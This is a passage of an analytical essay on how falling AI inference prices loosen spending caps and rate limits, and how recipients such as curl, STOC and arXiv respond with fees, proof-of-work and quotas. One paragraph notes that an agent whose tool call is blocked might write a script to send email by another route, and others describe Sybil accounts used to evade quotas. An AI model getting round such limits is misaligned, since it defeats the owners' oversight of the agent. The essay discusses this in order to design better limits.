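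Rate limits do restrain large groups of agents. About 670 agents, each making a call every ten seconds, would reach Anthropic's limit of 4,000 requests a minute. OpenAI advises customers who send at least a million input tokens a minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and it may reject requests if traffic rises too fast. That would stop a sudden surge, but a customer who follows the advice can still increase traffic about fivefold in an hour.

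A customer can set much lower rate limits. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains how to limit the requests and tokens for each model in a project. A project limited to ten requests a minute for one model can't send that model more than 14,400 in a day, whatever they cost.

A limit on requests stays the same when prices fall, but the provider can still raise it. An October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* listed limits of 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute for Opus 4 models, apparently for the smallest accounts. The lowest standard limits for Opus 5.5 are 80 times as high for requests and 67 times as high for input tokens, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic has since reorganised its tiers.

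Subscriptions often have one usage limit for a session of a few hours and another for the week, and both apply automatically. A session limit forces a busy agent to pause, and a weekly limit can stop it for days, as it did for the Codex users whose agents used up a week's allowance on waiting. But the allowance can be large enough for a subscriber to run an agent around the clock, as OpenClaw's users did, and a provider can raise it when serving the model gets cheaper.

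### A $50 cap one year later

Suppose a user caps an agent's spending at $50 a day. If the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of *f* each year, the cap that allows the same amount of work after *t* years is

cap = $50 / *f* ᵗ

| Yearly fall in price | Work that $50 buys after one year | Cap for the original amount of work after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (average) | 13 times as much | $3.85 | $0.30 |
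| 4.7-fold (older abilities) | 4.7 times as much | about $10.60 | $2.26 |

To hold activity constant, the user would have to cut the cap by about 19% every month at the faster rate, or 12% at the slower one. Few people are likely to do that. At today's price of $1.61 for a cached 50-call run on Opus 5.5, the cap allows 31 runs a day. If the price fell thirteenfold, the cap would allow about 400 runs of the same quality, and a user whose agent does 31 would have no reason to look at the setting. The same price drop would allow a single uncached run to be almost four times as long.

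A spending cap can also loosen all at once. List prices rarely change, so the cap may loosen only when the user switches to a newer model that does the same work for less money. Whoever chooses the model then changes how much the agent can do, perhaps without thinking about the cap.

A $50 cap still works for a user who only wants to avoid a large bill. But as prices fall, it does less to protect the people who receive what the agent sends. If each run produces one message, they could get 400 messages a day instead of 31 for the same money.

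### Counting actions, recipients or time

A limit of 20 messages a day allows 20 messages at any token price. Each way of counting leaves a different gap, however.

| What the limit counts | Effect of cheaper tokens | How an agent can still do too much |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Loosens as the price falls | More calls to a cheaper model |
| Steps | None | One step runs a script with thousands of actions |
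| Time | None | Faster calls, or more agents at once |
| Messages | None | One message goes to thousands of people |
| Recipients | None | One person gets hundreds of messages |

An agent that contacts people probably needs limits on both messages and recipients. A time limit is most useful for an agent that works slowly. The accounting agent did its damage in less than an hour, so a one-hour limit wouldn't have helped.

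Developers can build these limits with tools they already have. Anthropic's toolkit lets them run their own code before each tool call, for example to count messages and reject any after the twentieth. Anthropic says that a model whose request is rejected typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. If the agent can also use a command line with internet access, it might write a script that sends the email another way. A company can prevent this by enforcing the limit at a point that every message has to pass through, such as its mail server.

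OpenAI recommends similar limits for businesses that build products on its models. It suggests offering automated social media posting only to trusted customers, capping each user's activity, and considering a manual review for anyone who goes over the cap.

An action limit works only if somebody thought of the harmful action in advance, whereas a dollar cap also covers calls that nobody anticipated. It therefore makes sense to keep the cap as a backstop and to count messages, payments and deletions separately.

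### Limits that don't follow the user

Each provider counts only what customers buy from it, so someone with a lowest-tier account at each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can spend a total of $1,250 a month. OpenAI sets its rate limits for organisations and projects, not individuals, so a person who belongs to two organisations can use both allowances.

Providers' limits don't apply to an open model running on a home computer. The owner can still set a limit, but a spending cap may not work. In Docker's software, a local model with no listed price adds nothing to the total cost, so an agent could run indefinitely under a 50-cent cap. The owner would have to give the model a price, or cap tokens or time instead.

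A limit on each agent doesn't restrain someone who starts many. If each agent is capped at 200 steps, 1,000 agents can still take 200,000. A company can deal with this by sending all its agents' calls through one system with a shared limit. A spammer has no reason to do so, and can delete a limit that gets in the way.

Of these limits, only those that providers set can restrain deliberate misuse, and providers' monthly caps are in dollars. Suppose a spammer on OpenAI's lowest paid tier uses Luna at 1.25 cents a call and sends a message with every tenth call. The $500 monthly cap stops them after 40,000 calls, or 4,000 messages. If the price fell to a thirteenth and OpenAI left the cap unchanged, they could send 52,000 messages a month.

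### What tight limits cost

A limit that stops a runaway agent will also interrupt some useful work. In the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer describes being unable to retrieve results from agents that reached OpenAI's step limit partway through a task. LangChain warns that complex tasks may reach its default limit even when nothing is wrong. Its software rejects limits below 25 steps because they would break valid runs.

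The user still pays for an interrupted run. If a cap stops the uncached 50-call run on Opus 5.5 after 40 calls, the user has already spent $8.24 of the $12.30. Some software reduces this waste. Anthropic's toolkit can resume a session after it hits a limit, and OpenAI's *Running agents* shows developers how to return a prepared message instead of an error.

Hard limits can also stop work too early. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Google customer complains that requests had failed for about 15 hours with only ¥9,089 spent. The cause is unclear. A customer in that position may well remove the cap, and a Google Cloud cap lifted by hand stays off for the rest of the month unless the customer raises the amount.

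Cheaper tokens also give an agent's owner less reason to set a tight limit. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, one gets stuck and would make 10,000 calls before anyone noticed. A cap of 200 calls per run prevents 9,800 of those calls but also ruins ten useful runs worth $20 each. At 25 cents a call, the cap saves $2,450 and costs $200 in lost work. At 1.25 cents a call, it saves only $122.50 and still costs $200, so the owner is better off without it. If every fiftieth call sends a message to someone else, removing the cap lets the stuck run send 196 more messages.

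## What can the people and services that agents act on do?

People who receive what agents send can charge for it, make the sender's computer do some work first, or limit how much each person may send. Each of these restores some of the limit on sending that cheap inference removed. But none makes reading faster, and reading now takes more effort than sending.

### Nine cents to write, $36 to read

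Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, quotes an example from Contrast Security in his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 possible flaws. If an engineer spent half an hour on each, checking them all would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check, roughly 400 times as much. The half hour is an assumption by Contrast, which sells security software, but Stenberg says that assessing a report at curl takes hours to days.

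If the scan became thirteen times cheaper, the ratio would be about 1 to 5,300, and the reader would save nothing.

Reviewers can use AI too, but an AI filter would solve the problem permanently only if it kept improving as fast as submissions grew. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes the work of review as *V* × *L*, where *V* is the number of submissions and *L* is the time each one takes. This has to stay below *C*, the total time that reviewers have. If *V* doubles every year, doubling the number of reviewers would offset one year of growth. An AI filter that removed nine-tenths of the work would offset a little over three years.

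That may happen where a computer can settle the question, such as whether a formal mathematical proof is correct. In other cases, somebody still has to take responsibility for the decision and also check the filter.

### A conference with twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026. For 2027, its public list showed 1,665 just after the November deadline, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had expected. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, also rose, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

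Some of the extra papers may solve problems that people care about, but the 99 members of STOC's committee still have to judge them. The total comes to about 17 papers per member, compared with eight if the same committee had received 800.

STOC responded before the deadline with several experimental rules. Each author may appear on at most five papers. Submissions carry their authors' names, and anyone can read them. An author of each paper must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all authors to be human and lets them request exceptions.

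STOC's limit of five papers per author is loose, and mainly stops a single author from sending 50. At five papers each, 333 people working alone could have filled the whole list, and the rule does not limit the number of first-time submitters.

The video is a more interesting rule because the sender does most of the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a visible author, not an AI-generated one, to give the talk. Watching all 1,665 videos would take about 700 hours. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, so an author who doesn't understand the paper has to learn it or risk rejection. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, so the number remaining may be lower than 1,665, which was counted before the video deadline.

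### After curl stopped paying

The curl project paid for reports of security flaws from April 2019 until the end of January 2026, spending over $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Stenberg says the rewards ended because of AI-generated nonsense, worse reports from people, and reporters who would argue at length for a finding but not help fix it.

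The rewards averaged about $1,150 per confirmed flaw, so even with a one-in-twenty chance of success, a report was worth roughly $57 to its sender. A cached 50-call run on Claude Opus 5.5 costs $1.61, so a run would have been worth making even at a one-in-700 chance of success. But the money can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no meaningful increase in reports over the same period.

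Removing the reward reduced the number of reports only briefly. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. They were also much better, with 15% to 16% describing real vulnerabilities. Removing the reward may have driven away people who sent junk, but better models probably mattered more, since maintainers of 27 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

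Reports of real flaws turned out to be harder to deal with than invented ones. A maintainer can close an invented report, but Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring a real flaw because an AI found it would betray curl's users. In September 2025, curl's security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, according to a passage quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). In October, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of about ten a day for several days. If each report takes the team six hours in total, the September 2025 rate took about 21 hours a week, and the October rate would take 420, which is more than the 280 hours that seven people working full time have.

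In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from Anthropic's scanning service, which it had asked to join. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports how the maintainers classified them after days of work.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix proposed for the last one would have created the flaw that the report warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings identified something worth fixing, so a filter that blocked the email would have done curl some harm. Each finding had little value, however. Most described situations that no user had ever run into, and Stenberg was considering leaving the scheme.

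The project also stopped accepting reports for the whole of July, which Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls possibly its best decision in a long while. The maintainers feared a backlog, but only seven reports arrived in the first week of August, according to Stenberg's email of 8 August. Some reporters may have given up or gone to other projects. Attackers may also have found some of the unreported flaws, and Stenberg acknowledged that nobody could yet know.

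Since 26 October, curl has handled all but the most serious reports in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, expects this to spread the work among more people, not to reduce it. But it also lets attackers read about a flaw before users have the fix. In an email of 21 November, Stenberg wrote that new volunteers had come forward and that the number of reports varied a lot, with only eight in one week of November, none of them a real vulnerability. Even so, on 5 December he put off another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner because the team had a release to finish.

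### Charging a fee

A fee *F* raises the cost of an attempt directly, so the earlier rule for when one is worth making (chance times gain must exceed cost) becomes

*pV* > *c* + *F*

Unlike the price of tokens, the fee doesn't fall when AI improves, and the money goes to the person who does the reading.

Patent offices have long charged for the work that an application creates. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent protects) after the fifteenth and for each page after the thirty-fifth. According to research that Naito cites, applicants filed fewer claims after the office introduced excess-claims fees in 2008. They kept the same breadth of protection but gave up depth. In the United States, where extra claims cost money but extra length is effectively free, patent descriptions have grown longer for more than two decades. A fee can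 therefore reduce the thing it is charged on, such as claims, and still leave examiners with nearly as much to read.

Naito's main objection is that a fee taxes high-volume senders without limiting them. A company that expects to earn $500 from each of 10,000 filings will pay a $100 fee on every one. A fee high enough to stop the company would exclude many people with less money. A comparison of four senders, which ignores the small cost of inference, shows the problem.

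| Sender | Expected gain in money | With a $1 fee | With a $10 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the dubious security report described earlier | 10 cents | Stops | Stops |
| Person making a false benefits claim | $5 | Sends it | Stops |
| Bounty hunter at curl in 2025 | About $57 | Sends it | Sends it |
| Volunteer who has found a real flaw | Nothing | May send it | Probably stops |

The $10 fee deters volunteers but not bounty hunters. Charging it at a benefits office would also be cruel, because an honest claimant may not have $10.

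People have often suggested that Stenberg charge a fee for submitting reports. He has rejected the idea for now because it would deter some people with real findings. International payments and refund disputes would also add to the maintainers' work. A deposit that the project returns for valid reports would be fairer to honest senders, but somebody would have to read every report to decide which deposits to return.

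Naito's objection matters less if the fee covers the full cost of reading. At $36 a finding, Contrast Security's 3,560 findings would bring in enough to pay the engineers who check them, so a high-volume sender would be a good customer. A patent office can use the money to train more examiners, though that takes time. A volunteer project may have only a handful of people who know its code well enough, and money doesn't quickly produce more of them.

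### Making the sender's computer work

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed another kind of charge, now called proof-of-work, to deter junk email. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle tied to each message before sending it. Solving the puzzle takes a moderate amount of computing, but the recipient's computer can check the answer almost instantly. If each puzzle took one second, someone who sends ten emails a day would hardly notice, but sending a million emails would keep one processor core busy for more than 11 days.

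Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in their 2004 paper *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work*. As Naito summarises it, a puzzle easy enough for legitimate senders is almost no burden to an attacker with more computing power. Senders who use hijacked computers, like the spammers behind the Storm network, don't pay for the electricity.

The idea has returned as a defence against crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, often to collect text for AI companies. Many websites now use a free program called Anubis, which gives a visitor's browser a puzzle before showing the page. The browser combines a string of characters from the site with one number after another and runs each combination through a standard scrambling function, until a result begins with enough zeros. If the site requires four zeros in base 16, this takes 16⁴, or about 65,500, tries on average. The site checks the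 answer in one try and gives the browser a cookie, a small file that lets it keep browsing for a while without another puzzle.

The cost to the visitor is tiny. If a processor core rents for 4 cents an hour, one second of its time costs

$0.04 / 3,600 ≈ $0.000011

or about a thousandth of a cent. An uncached call to GPT-5.6 Luna in the earlier 50-call run costs 1.25 cents on average, over a thousand times as much. For an agent that calls a model to read each page, the puzzle adds less than 0.1% to the cost. To double that cost, it would have to occupy the core for nearly 19 minutes, and no human visitor would wait that long to read a page.

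Even a simple crawler that uses no model could solve a million such puzzles for about $11. Anubis probably helps mainly because many crawlers can't run the script that contains the puzzle. That protection lasts only until developers adapt their crawlers, and it doesn't stop agents that control an ordinary browser, which runs the script automatically.

Proof-of-work helps protect privacy, since the site doesn't need to know who the visitor is. But it excludes people who block scripts and makes those with old phones wait longest. It can also shut out harmless crawlers, such as those that archive the web, unless the site makes exceptions for them.

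### Limiting each person

A quota can stop a sender whom no reasonable fee would deter. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month. The same year, the software project curl reduced to two the number of code changes a contributor can have open at once. Curl's limit adjusts to the maintainers' pace. If each change stays open for a week, a contributor can send about two a week, and if the maintainers fall behind, the contributor has to wait longer.

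In January, Stenberg wrote that code changes were less of a problem than security reports, because about 200 automatic checks had to pass before anyone needed to look at a change. By October the number of AI-assisted changes was rising steeply, and some contributors didn't seem to understand what their agents had produced. The checks had reduced how much people had to read, but people still had to read some of the changes themselves.

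A quota for each person, unlike a limit on each agent, also restricts someone who runs many agents. It works only if one person can't easily pose as many people, a tactic security researchers call a Sybil attack. Under a quota of two papers a month, someone who opens 100 free arXiv accounts can submit 200.

Making accounts cost money helps less than it seems to, because the cost is spread over every submission an account makes. If a false identity costs $12 and lasts a year, and the quota is two submissions a month, each of the 24 submissions costs 50 cents. If the identity lasts ten years, each submission costs 5 cents.

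Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, turn this observation into a general result. They consider the lowest cost, *C*(*s*, *T*), of having as much influence as *s* separate people for *T* rounds. The cost grows more slowly than *s* × *T* if the resource behind the influence has four properties:

- its owner can divide it into parts
- twice as much of it gives twice the influence
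- it is still there to use in the next round
- its owner can move it between identities

Money and computing hardware have all four, so someone can buy influence once and keep using it. The cost grows at least in proportion to *s* × *T* if each participant needs a separate channel and nobody can transfer what the channel provides or save it for later, as with a person's presence at a particular time.

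If a site asks each user for a refundable $100 deposit, posing as 100 people ties up $10,000, whether for one year or ten. If the site instead requires each user to attend a 15-minute check every week, and people can be hired to do this for $30 an hour, posing as 100 people costs $39,000 in the first year and $390,000 over ten.

However, this result describes how the cost grows, not how large it is. Someone who rents a processor core to solve puzzles pays for every puzzle, but at a thousandth of a cent each, the expense hardly matters. The resource also has to be expensive, as human time usually is.

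Naito therefore wants people to give up some of their own time when they exceed a quota. In the example design, they wait for about two hours at an office that checks their identity before and after. If someone values their time at $30 an hour, the dubious security report, worth 10 cents, stops being worthwhile once it takes 12 seconds of that time, and the false benefits claim, worth $5, once it takes ten minutes. But a filing worth $10,000 would justify over 330 hours of waiting, so a rich sender would hire people to wait. Naito doesn't recommend the waiting office as it stands, partly because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away. STOC's video similarly takes up the author's time but, unlike the waiting, produces something useful.

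A quota can also increase the work of reviewing each submission, because people who can submit only two papers a year to a journal have a reason to put more into each one. In Naito's simulations, a limit on submissions kept the work within reviewers' capacity for 30 years if the work per submission stayed the same. If the work per submission grew by 10% to 40% a year, reviewers were typically overloaded within five years, even with the limit. These growth rates are assumptions, but the difference shows why limiting the number of submissions may not be enough.

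### Proving that you are one person

The most reliable quotas require the most personal information. World ID, which Maleki and colleagues discuss, uses biometric checks to give each human a single credential. People can't take part if the system wrongly rejects them or if they don't want to provide biometric data. The credential also stops working as a limit if people sell it or let an agent use it freely, and people short of money have the strongest reason to sell.

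With Privacy Pass, a user receives anonymous tokens that a site can accept without learning who the user is. Some versions limit how many tokens each person gets. This could let a site enforce a quota without knowing who its users are, but the organisation that issues the tokens still needs some way to recognise a person who asks twice.

Naito argues that institutions should keep only a pseudonymous link between an identity check and a submission, delete it once they no longer need it for audits, and not share it with one another. The check needs its own justification where people could previously take part without proving who they were, as in much of academic publishing.

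STOC no longer lets authors submit anonymously. Its organisers want authors to stand behind their work, and names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. But reviewers may favour famous authors. This matters most to unknown researchers, who are also the most likely to look suspicious when they submit an ambitious paper. For someone reporting wrongdoing or a flaw in a powerful company's software, losing anonymity could be worse than paying any fee.

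### Which response fits where

The best choice depends mainly on what a sender hopes to gain, and on whether the recipient already knows who the sender is.

| Recipient | Response that fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patent office | A fee that covers the cost of review, with discounts for small applicants | Rich applicants can still send a great deal |
| Website under load from crawlers | Proof-of-work, as a temporary measure | Crawlers can learn to solve the puzzles |
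| Conference or journal | A quota for each author, plus some of the author's time | Authors lose anonymity |
| Benefits office | A limit on open claims for each verified person | People without documents need another route |
| Open-source project, for code | Automatic tests and a limit on open changes | New accounts evade the limit |
| Open-source project, for security reports | Automatic tests that reproduce the flaw, and shared reading | Attackers may see flaws before users have the fix |

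A benefits office usually has to establish who a claimant is before paying anything, so it needs little new information to enforce a quota. Security reports are the hardest case. A project can't safely refuse someone's sixth report, because it may describe a serious flaw, and a fee would discourage the people the project most wants to hear from. AI tools now often supply a working demonstration of the flaw, which a computer can run before anyone reads the report. Running it confirms that something goes wrong, but a person still has to decide whether it is dangerous, and Stenberg finds that the tools are poor at judging this.

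A fee is the closest substitute for high inference prices, because it discourages the same low-value attempts. But Base could charge every trading bot on its network, while a maintainer can charge only for submissions to their own project. A small fee at curl doesn't protect the next project on a sender's list, and may even encourage the sender to go there instead.

Quotas have the same gap. Suppose 10,000 projects each accept two reports a month from any one person. A sender could then submit 20,000 reports a month without exceeding any project's limit, and no project would notice anything unusual. The price of inference applied to every report, whichever project received it. Those 20,000 reports would have cost $10,000 at 50 cents each, and they cost $800 at 4 cents each.

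To limit each sender's total, the projects would have to recognise the same sender everywhere. They could share identity records, which Naito rejects as a surveillance system. Anonymous tokens that many sites accept would be less intrusive, but the sites would have to agree on who issues them and how many each person gets.
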